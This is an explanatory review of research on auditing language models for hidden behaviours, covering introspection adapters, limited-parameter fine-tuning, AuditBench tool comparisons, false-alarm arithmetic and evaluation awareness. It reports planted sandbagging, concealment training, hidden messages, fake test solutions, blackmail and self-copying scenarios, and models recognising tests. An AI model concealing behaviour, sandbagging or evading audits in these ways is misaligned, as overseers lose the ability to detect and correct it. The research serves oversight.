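The teachers in the last row had undergone secrecy training with KTO, a method that learns from answers marked good or bad. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that models trained with KTO confess less often. KTO may teach stronger concealment, or it may damage the model's ability to describe its behaviour. Natural language autoencoders identified the behaviour 32–41% of the time for the ordinary teachers but only 5–6% for the KTO teachers, which favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, a method that relies on the teacher representing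 its own behaviour would have little to transfer.

The experiments did not include models that write out their reasoning or models that recognise audits and evade them. The researchers' larger argument, that distillation could expose a model able to detect tests, remains untested.

### How easily a copy takes up a behaviour

A copy can also reveal a behaviour without describing it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a copy on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small, random share of its parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some narrow context should need a smaller change to show it everywhere than a model without it.

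For the travel assistant, the auditor would write a few hundred conversations in which an assistant promotes Halden to everyone. She would train the copy for about 100 steps with, say, 5% of the parameters free to change, then test it on new questions. She would repeat this with every parameter free and compare the results:

R = score with a fraction p of the parameters / score with all parameters

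If the copy scored 48 out of 100 with 5% of the parameters and 80 with all of them, R would be 0.6. That number means little without a comparison, so she would also run the test on other models, or use examples that promote a different chain. The comparison would show no difference if she let so many parameters change that every model learned to promote Halden, or so few that none did.

Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehaved only when told in the system prompt that nobody would review their answers, and five matching models that never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompt designed to extract a confession failed to distinguish the two groups. The researchers could distinguish them by training 5% of the parameters, because each model with a hidden behaviour learned that behaviour faster than its counterpart.

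Kane and colleagues then screened 13 AuditBench models using criteria they had fixed in advance. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3-14B did. Seven models passed, and they report that their method separated all seven from Qwen3-14B. But the screening removed the models with the weakest or least reliable behaviour, so the result does not show how the method would perform on those. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, for a model sceptical of AI regulation, they used answers that dismissed companies' internal safety checks.

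The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search by Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express apparent distress after several turns, learned to do so with a smaller share of parameters free to change than two comparison models needed.

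An auditor still has to suspect the behaviour before she can write examples of it. She doesn't have to know what triggers it, but she can't use this method to find the trigger.

### Can the training create a false confession?

The most serious objection to these methods is that a model trained to disclose hidden behaviours may report ones it doesn't have. Every variant in the introspection adapter's main training set had a behaviour to report, so "nothing unusual" was never the right answer. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports, which often describe behaviours from the training set. The problem is worst when they apply the adapter to M itself.

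The researchers' main defence is DPO, and they also compared models with and without a behaviour. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers from two models built to underperform described the model as deliberately underperforming, compared with 15.8% of answers from models built to do other things. However, the researchers had no harmless model of the same size for comparison. In a separate experiment, they added yes-or-no questions to the training, and the adapter could then be used to detect with over 90% accuracy whether a model had a named behaviour.

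Yes-or-no questions need their own control. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) examines experiments in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Adding the direction made "yes" more likely, but it had almost exactly the same effect on a factual question whose correct answer was "no". Across 40 settings, the correlation between the two effects was 0.999. Without the factual question, researchers would have mistaken a general tendency to agree for introspection.

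The introspection adapter may have a similar weakness. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that misleading and even neutral openings led the adapter to give false reports almost every time. It also reports that a steering vector for a persona matched the adapter's detection rate. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector at one layer more than doubled correct reports, and they take this to mean that the model already has the information and needs only light prompting. They may be right, but a vector that made the model more likely to confess in general would also produce correct reports, along with false ones.

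Kutsyk and Zieliński tested their adapter on a model with no planted behaviour, whose fine-tuning had only reinforced a tendency to give thorough answers. With SAR, the model mentioned its thoroughness in response to 72% of questions, up from 55%. With the introspection adapter, it did so for only 36%, and most of its other answers named quirks it didn't have. Across all eight models, 59% of answers with the introspection adapter described the wrong distinctive behaviour, compared with 29% for SAR. Independent raters found a smaller improvement, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7.

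Other controls suggest that SAR's correct reports come from the model. Replacing the behaviour direction with a random one produced no correct reports. The researchers also trained SAR on five successive versions of a model that was learning to switch to French. The hit rate was at most 8% before the model had largely acquired the habit and above 50% afterwards, although the training data was the same throughout. Even so, 29% is a high rate of false leads. A correct report can also include an invented trigger, such as a claim that the model switches to French when a user greets it in Spanish. An auditor can test the claimed trigger by sending the original model the same request with and without the greeting.

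Prasanna and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with a teacher that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the students confessed at most 1.5% of the time. The rate reached 16.5% for encouraging emotional attachment and for self-promotion, but students of teachers with these behaviours confessed 100% and 97% of the time. The question itself seems to prompt most of the false confessions, because the student already gave them 9% and 6.5% of the time before distillation. This is the most direct test of the objection in any of the four papers, and the result supports Prasanna and colleagues' method, at least for models whose behaviour and training resemble AuditBench's.

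Limited-parameter fine-tuning doesn't ask the model to describe its behaviour, so it avoids invented descriptions. But it can still mislead if a model learns the suspected behaviour quickly for some other reason, such as the behaviour being simple. Kane and colleagues therefore compare the target with other models, and the suspected behaviour with unrelated ones, such as answering in Greek or mentioning birds. They have not established how often the method raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour.

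Auditors might eventually be able to check a model's reports about itself by examining its internal components. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences. With enough training, some models began to report those preferences accurately without being trained to. The researchers then estimated which internal components contributed to the choices and which to the reports, and found significantly more overlap in models whose reports were accurate. An auditor could measure this overlap without knowing whether a report was true, but the evidence so far comes from artificial preferences in a controlled experiment.

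## Whether access to internals finds more than questioning

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic held an auditing game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three found it. The model puts chocolate into recipes, one of dozens of habits it had learned because reward models supposedly favour them. The result shows that people with auditing tools can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but four teams are too few to show which tools were responsible.

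Auditors did worse in a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to underperform deliberately and another tried to identify them. According to Shenoy and colleagues, ten detection methods, including questioning, probes and further training, all failed to identify the models reliably. The result therefore doesn't support either side of the disagreement.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist attempts to extract its objective. They had it write the user's messages, or complete a text describing the assistant in the third person. These two techniques had revealed something about reward model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively, with the original model, but both rates were close to zero with the rebuilt one.

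Looking inside the rebuilt model was more productive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model. Its feature 30277 was active when the rebuilt model exploited quite different biases, such as adding a country's population in brackets, writing unnecessary decimal places and recommending films. The feature was also active on the invented documents that had taught the model about these biases. The activations therefore showed a connection between the habits that was not apparent from the model's answers.

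An auditor might not have found that connection, though. The researchers already knew the objective and chose the feature from the 20 that were most active on prompts from the model's training data. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry. The researchers were unsure whether it would have helped a team in a real game.

### How AuditBench compares the tools

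A better comparison needs many target models and an auditor who can start afresh each time. AuditBench, from February 2026, provides both. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, making 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. One model withholds information from users who might harm animals, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

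The researchers planted the behaviours in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had shown the behaviour in tests. During an audit, the system prompt identifies every target model as PRISM-4.

The researchers also trained the models in two ways not to disclose the behaviour. Both began with conversations in which a model confessed, and a language model rewrote the answers to remove the confession. Supervised fine-tuning taught some models to imitate the rewritten answers. KTO also penalised the original confessions, which made the models less likely to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before this stage, and those trained on conversations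 in about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the target model and add to its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it must reduce its findings to ten guesses. It succeeds if a language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour.

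The agent audits each model 16 times with each tool, so every overall success rate is an average over 896 audits. The scoring is generous, because an auditor with ten guesses about a real model would have to check each one without an answer key.

### What the agent found with each tool

The best results came from questioning:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
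| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target model on all of them and gives the agent the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat. The advantage therefore came from the number and variety of prompts, not just from prefilling an answer or omitting the chat markers.

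The white-box tools were less flexible than the scaffolded tools. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle each returned results from the same 50 generic prompts. The agent couldn't apply them to a suspicious answer in its own conversation, and it couldn't choose the oracle's question. With the scaffolded tools, it could give the helper a hint about what to test. AuditBench tested only these versions of the tools, and a more interactive white-box tool might do better.

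Petri scored low partly because the researchers used 106 default seed instructions, which mostly gave the target model opportunities for serious sabotage. Even so, agents with the Petri transcripts identified undue deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. They identified the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. An auditor could reasonably use both methods, but agents with Petri often relied on its transcripts instead of asking their own questions.

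### How the target's training changes the ranking

The target model's training affected the results about as much as the choice of tool. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents and their secrecy from supervised fine-tuning were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. The average was 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and then undergone KTO.

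White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group of models, where their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. That average includes honesty steering, which did 11 percentage points worse than chat on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. On models trained on conversations and given the milder secrecy training, the white-box average was within a point of chat's. On models trained with KTO, the white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat.

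Scaffolded text completion also leads because of its results on the models that learned from documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of those with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% of audits of those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups of models are the same size, so it averaged only about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. The technique probably works so well on the document models because completing plain text resembles the way they learned their behaviour.

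In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with a hidden behaviour would resemble most. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

### A model that opposes AI regulation

One AuditBench model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation, so an auditor who never raises the subject is unlikely to notice. With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in only 1 of 16 audits of the version in the easiest group.

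With the sparse autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 cases. The tool listed features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, although the prompts were generic. The agent used these features to decide what to ask about, and questioned the model on AI policy until its answers confirmed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

The activation oracle did better still, succeeding in 14 of 16. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16, so access to activations was not essential. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools and choose settings, such as how many of the autoencoder's features to discard as noise. Its results may overstate how well the tools would work on an unfamiliar model.

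White-box tools did not help with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user-turn sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of a version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of a version trained on conversations. The white-box tools may have failed because their generic prompts did not cause the model to represent Anthropic's researchers.

### Why good evidence may not help the agent

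Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool outside the agent's audits by running it on fixed inputs. Language models then judged whether the output contained evidence of the planted behaviour, or guessed the behaviour from the output alone. Some tools did well on these tests but did not improve the agent's audits. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

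One problem is that agents don't use a good tool enough. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent never tried it. Agents with the ordinary version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. When agents used prefilling, they often began the answer with words that the model would probably have written anyway.

A noisy tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target model about a third as many test messages as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their messages to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri hardly ever raised. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have. The agent noticed that the steered and normal answers differed and spent its time investigating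 the false confession.

The remaining difficulty is interpreting the evidence. For a model that writes fake solutions to impossible programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. A person who knew the answer would see the connection, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. They made similar mistakes with evidence from questioning. Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

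A low score in AuditBench can therefore mean that the tool found little, or that the agent failed to use what the tool found. But an auditor needs a tool that leads to a correct finding. Developers of white-box tools can reasonably argue that better presentation would help, since scaffolding raised the success rate of text completion by more than 20 points, but they still have to show that it would also help tools that read activations.

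### Introspection adapters and a correction to the scores

In April 2026 Shenoy and colleagues reported that their introspection adapter had a 59% success rate on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next best method and 44% for the best white-box tool. Scaffolded text completion now scores 58.0%, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one percentage point.

Even that comparison is unreliable, because the AuditBench models have changed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they checked, almost always with models trained with KTO. They traced it to the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the KTO examples used a user's message as the desired answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments.

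Shenoy and colleagues' comparison predates these new results. KTO models make up half of AuditBench, so a fair comparison requires running the adapter on the corrected set. The published figures don't establish which method is better.

The adapter's score also depends on its training data. Its developers report that including harmless role-play among the training categories reduced the average rate of correct self-reports on some AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The 59% comes from an adapter trained on a combination of six categories, which they used because it gave the best overall performance. This selection may have inflated the score somewhat.

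An auditor needs the model's weights to attach the adapter, but she then asks questions and reads the answers without interpreting any activations. The method therefore does not belong clearly to either side of the disagreement. Its strong result supports giving auditors access to weights, even if tools that read activations add little.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Supporters of white-box tools can object that AuditBench makes hidden behaviour too easy to find by questioning. Flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user show up in ordinary answers, so an auditor hardly needs to look inside the model. A better test would use behaviour that can't be found from the answers alone.

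*Pando* (2026) sets up such a test. Each model learns a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten named attributes. Every agent sees the model's decisions on the same ten random cases and must predict its decisions on new ones. Some agents also receive a white-box tool's output for those ten cases. A rule that branches four times can have 16 end points, more than ten cases can cover. Any improvement from the tool should therefore come from information that the ten decisions did not provide.

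This design isolates what activations add, but it removes the main advantage of questioning, which is that an auditor can choose each question after seeing the last answer. An ordinary auditor could change one attribute at a time until the decision changed, while an agent in this test has to work with ten random cases.

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their chat quality averaged 85.7% of the original model's. The models scored only 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. Retraining them with direct preference optimisation improved both scores significantly. The logit lens became more useful mainly on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality recovered most.

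They found a similar pattern in 19 of the small models that Szablewski and colleagues had trained to have harmless oddities. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Tests on damaged models may therefore underestimate what the lens can do. But the damage varied with the training method, and the method could have affected the lens's performance in other ways.

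Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by mixing the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

If q is 1, the model keeps the full effect of training. If q is 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. If q is 0, the planted behaviour disappears. The researcher looks for the value of q that preserves the behaviour with the least damage.

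Damage to the models probably explains only part of the AuditBench results. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the corrected models and found that they kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but sometimes invented facts or went off topic.

Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. Kane and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models, and six did not show their planted behaviour clearly enough to pass. However, those models were based on Qwen3-14B. The main AuditBench scores come from the Llama versions, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the ordinary Llama model did.

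Sceptics of white-box tools make the opposite complaint, that planted behaviour is too easy to detect from a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the traces Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning may make the AuditBench models easier to audit than models whose behaviour developed more gradually. But AuditBench did not give its agent one of the best tools for reading these models, Minder and colleagues' method of subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

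### Would a stronger agent change the result?

Claude Haiku 4.5 may be too weak to use complicated evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. A stronger agent might recognise that features for programming competitions suggest fake test solutions. But it might also write better questions, so using a stronger agent would not necessarily favour white-box tools.

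Karvonen and colleagues offer some evidence on this point. Activation oracles and both kinds of autoencoder failed to help even Claude Opus 4.8 predict the effect of changing a prompt. Opus could use a tool up to five times per prediction and, with either kind of autoencoder, examine up to 32 tokens each time. The researchers also had another model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but still found no improvement.

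The agent did use the tools' output. Sometimes a tool revealed an association that the target model had memorised, which helped the agent predict correctly. Other times the tool missed the relevant information or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. This makes it harder to attribute AuditBench's modest white-box scores entirely to the agent's small size.

However, the agent in this experiment started with a known behaviour and a proposed cause, while an auditor usually has neither. The researchers also excluded steering and other changes to the activations, because an agent that could intervene in the model might come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the useful clue was just that regulation was worth asking about. A tool that gives such clues could help an auditor even if it cannot explain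 what causes a behaviour.

Natural language autoencoders, which AuditBench did not include, have helped in one audit of this more open-ended kind. They were used to search for the motive behind the chocolate recipes, though most attempts without training data still failed. An auditor who has the weights therefore has some reason to look inside a model when questioning fails. Based on the AuditBench results, she should first run a large and varied set of prompts, which costs less and more often reveals the behaviour.

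## What an audit finding proves, and what a clean audit does not

A family books an overpriced room on the travel assistant's advice and later learns that an auditor has accused the assistant of favouring Halden Hotels. The accusation could contain three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model tends to recommend Halden to families, that this tendency has a particular cause, and that the tendency produced the recommendation this family received.

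### Tendency, cause and single output

To prove a tendency, the auditor needs repeated samples and a comparison. She might send 100 hotel requests that mention children and the same 100 with the children left out. If the assistant puts Halden first in 60 of the requests with children and 10 of those without, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly instruct their investigator agent to record, for each suspected behaviour, the trigger, quotations from the model's answers, and similar prompts that did not produce the behaviour.

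To establish the cause, the auditor has to change the supposed cause and see whether the tendency disappears. If a line in the system prompt is responsible, deleting it should bring the 60 down sharply. If the cause is in the training data, the test is to retrain the model without that data, which is expensive and which usually only the developer can do. Auditors therefore often settle for finding data that would explain the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in foreign languages. They also investigated why Opus 4.6 sometimes kept answering 48 to a maths problem when its own working gave 24, and suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers attached. Such explanations are plausible, but without retraining the model, auditors can't rule out that something else contributed.

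The claim about a single output requires a counterfactual: what would the assistant have recommended to this family without the tendency? Rates give a partial answer. Suppose a comparable model with no preference recommends Halden to 15 of 100 families, because the hotels sometimes do suit them. The share of the assistant's 60 recommendations that are due to the preference is then:

(60 − 15) / 60 = 75%

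If the comparable model recommended Halden to 40 families, the share would be only 33%. The calculation assumes that the preference never steers a family away from Halden and that this family is typical of those in the test.

White-box access allows an auditor to examine one output more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". An explanation from a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, indicated that the model had planned this rhyme before starting the line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and converted the difference into a steering vector. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half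 the time, and replacing the activation outright did not change the rhyme. The evidence that the plan produced even this one word was therefore incomplete, although the researchers could rerun the prompt as often as they liked.

### How many flags are false alarms

Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a certain hidden behaviour. A test catches 59% of them, the success rate that Shenoy and colleagues reported for an agent with their introspection adapter on AuditBench. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other models. The 5% is an assumption, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the benchmark's success rates therefore don't measure false alarms. On average, the results would be:

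| Test result | Models with the behaviour | Models without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.9 | 49.5 | 55.4 |
| Clean | 4.1 | 940.5 | 944.6 |

Only 5.9 of the 55.4 flags are correct, or about 11%. If b is the share of models with the behaviour, s the share of those that the test catches, and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flag is correct is:

P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The result depends heavily on b, the share of models with the behaviour, which nobody knows for commercial models. If 100 of the 1,000 models had the behaviour, 57% of flags would be correct. Retesting would also make the flags more reliable. In the original example, if the auditor retested the flagged models using a method with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, about 3.5 models with the behaviour and 2.5 without it would still be flagged. In practice, the same harmless oddity could trigger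 both tests.

The 59% success rate also overstates how often an auditor limited to one accusation would be right, because an AuditBench agent succeeds if just one of ten guesses is correct. If every audit produced ten guesses and each successful audit included exactly one correct guess, 100 audits would produce 1,000 guesses, of which 59 would be right.

The agent's instructions tell it that somebody has planted a behaviour and urge it to keep searching even when it is certain it has found the behaviour. It would therefore probably produce a list of guesses for any model, even a harmless one, so the real false-alarm rate could be far above 5%. A better test would include harmless models and allow the agent to report that it found nothing. However, some guesses that count as wrong may be accurate, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the oddities that the underlying Llama model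 already had.

### A weak signal about one model

Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Claims of sandbagging appeared in 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models. That difference is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence about any one model.

If 10 of 1,000 models were sandbagging and an auditor flagged each model that made the claim in a single answer, she would flag about 3 sandbagging models and 156 others, so about 2% of her flags would be correct.

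Asking more questions helps up to a point. In 100 answers, she would expect about 33 claims from a sandbagging model and 16 from another model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But 15.8% is an average, and some ordinary models might make the claim in a third of their answers. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that a broader set of comparison models could reveal more variation.

The details of the answers were mostly wrong. A typical answer said that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the prompt included a password. This resembles the adapter's training examples more than what these models did. The adapter might also have responded to an unrelated feature, such as style, that the sandbagging models shared with those examples. For these reasons, the researchers do not conclude that the adapter definitely detects sandbagging.

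### What a clean result rules out

In the example with 1,000 models, 4.1 of the 944.6 clean results are wrong, so a clean result reduces the chance that a model has the behaviour from 1% to about 0.4%. That is an improvement, but a developer who announced that the audit found nothing would be leaving out how little the risk changed.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what follows when a fixed set of test prompts produces no harmful output. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence:

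p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a model misbehaves on none of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is 0.57%, or one prompt in 174. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 would pass such a test 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

Kaur rejects the conclusion that clean results are worthless. The calculation compares a riskier model, with harm rate p₁, to a safer one, with harm rate p₀:

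Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, so the safer model is roughly 14 times as likely to produce a clean result. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the clean result barely distinguishes the two. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might start from even odds and consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay. She would need 915 clean prompts if the suspected rate was 1%, but 92,097 if it was 0.01%.

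The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, but it assumes independent prompts. Test sets often contain many variations on one template, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If each template has m variations and the correlation between their results is ρ, the effective number of prompts is approximately:

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 25 variations per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 153 independent ones.

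Readers of companies' safety documents often can't do these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine such documents and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported 4 problem cases among 328 prompts. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card did not give the number of harmful answers, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

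Larger test sets become impractical for very rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples. Its alternative is importance sampling, which uses a steered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often and then corrects for the steering. In its basic form, the estimate is:

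p ≈ average of H(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

Here x is an answer from the steered model, H is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P and Q are the probabilities of x under the original and steered models. Suppose 20 of 100 steered answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000, from only 100 samples. The auditor must be able to steer the model and calculate these probabilities, and must know which harm to steer towards. The estimate will be too low if the steered model misses some kinds of harmful answer.

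### Contexts the auditor never tries

These calculations apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If none of the 520 prompts mentions children, a clean result gives no information about how often the travel assistant recommends Halden to families. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The difference is partly intentional, because the benchmarks imitate attacks. Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with.

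An investigator agent that adapts its questions can reach more contexts, but Kaur argues that such an audit counts as one trial, however many questions it contains, because each question depends on earlier answers. Interpreting a clean result requires knowing how often the same procedure catches models that have the behaviour and how often it flags models that don't. Planted behaviours can supply the first figure, though it may vary widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent discovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. If each new audit has the same chance of success, there is a 52% chance that ten audits would all miss the behaviour.

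A model can also do well on a test because it doesn't notice the situation being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated audits that use Inspect Petri to see whether models will weaken controls over themselves. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored 0, the best possible result, because they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their scores don't show what they would have done if they had.

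### When the model recognises the test

A clean result can also be misleading if the model was aware that it was being tested, and a model does not always mention this in its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for unstated awareness in Opus 4.6. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation for each token's activation, and had a grader model check whether the explanation referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

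Anthropic and the researchers report these rates for Opus 4.6:

| Setting | Transcripts with signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark | 26% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real claude.ai conversations from users who allowed training on their data | Less than 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never said it suspected a test. Both flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the researchers treated flagging rates up to about 5% as noise. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.

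Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent way to observe what the model represented. The researchers instead made three changes that should raise or lower awareness, and checked whether the measurements moved as expected. One of these, the comparison between tests and real use, supports the method, although tests also differ from ordinary conversations in subject and format.

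They also steered the model towards or away from the idea that it was being tested. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried when they steered towards the idea, and fell on all six when they steered away. This check is partly circular, because steering adds information about testing to the activations that the autoencoder then describes.

The remaining change made the prompts more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, but several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

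These checks support using the measurements to compare one test with another. They don't show that the model recognised 26% of SWE-bench problems as tests, because that percentage depends on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens per transcript. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a positive explanation, the method would flag 39% of transcripts with 50 tokens but only 10% with 10 tokens. The method can also miss obvious cases. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion more often than the autoencoder detected it. The method sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the explanations of tokens next to the statement showed no sign of awareness.

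A model's recognition that it is being tested does not prove that it behaved well because of the test. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence of such an effect, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after they had removed directions for words like "fake". Evaluation awareness also affects the catch rate that an auditor measures on planted models. If the target recognises the audit but the planted models don't, that rate will be too high for the target, and a clean result will be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

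### Whether the audited model caused the harm

An audit examines one version of a model in one configuration, and the harm may occur months later. By then, the developer may have updated the model without changing the product's name, and the deployer may have rewritten the system prompt. A system prompt can change behaviour without changing the weights. OpenAI used one to tell its programming tool not to mention goblins. Many assistants also store notes from earlier conversations and insert them into new ones, so the model can receive quite different text from two people who ask the same question on the same day.

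Audits can appear to conflict because they cover different configurations. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an outside audit of a language model that runs on users' devices. In the version open to developers, the model invented answers where it should have been cautious and refused questions it could safely have answered. The paper explicitly does not dispute the company's results for its private configurations.

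Small technical differences can change a model's output, so failing to reproduce an output later is weak evidence that the model never produced it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reward experiment with Opus 4.6, for example, was sensitive even to numerical details of the computation, and it apparently didn't replicate through the public interface.

An auditor can establish which version was in use only if somebody kept a record from the time of the harm. The record would need to identify the exact model, preferably with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if the weights do. It would also need to contain any adapters, the system prompt, and the complete text the model received, including stored memories, search results and other tool results. Finally, it would need the sampling settings, which control how much answers vary, and the settings of any output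 filter, which may have changed what the user saw. The user can save the visible conversation and its date, but the developer or deployer holds most of the rest.

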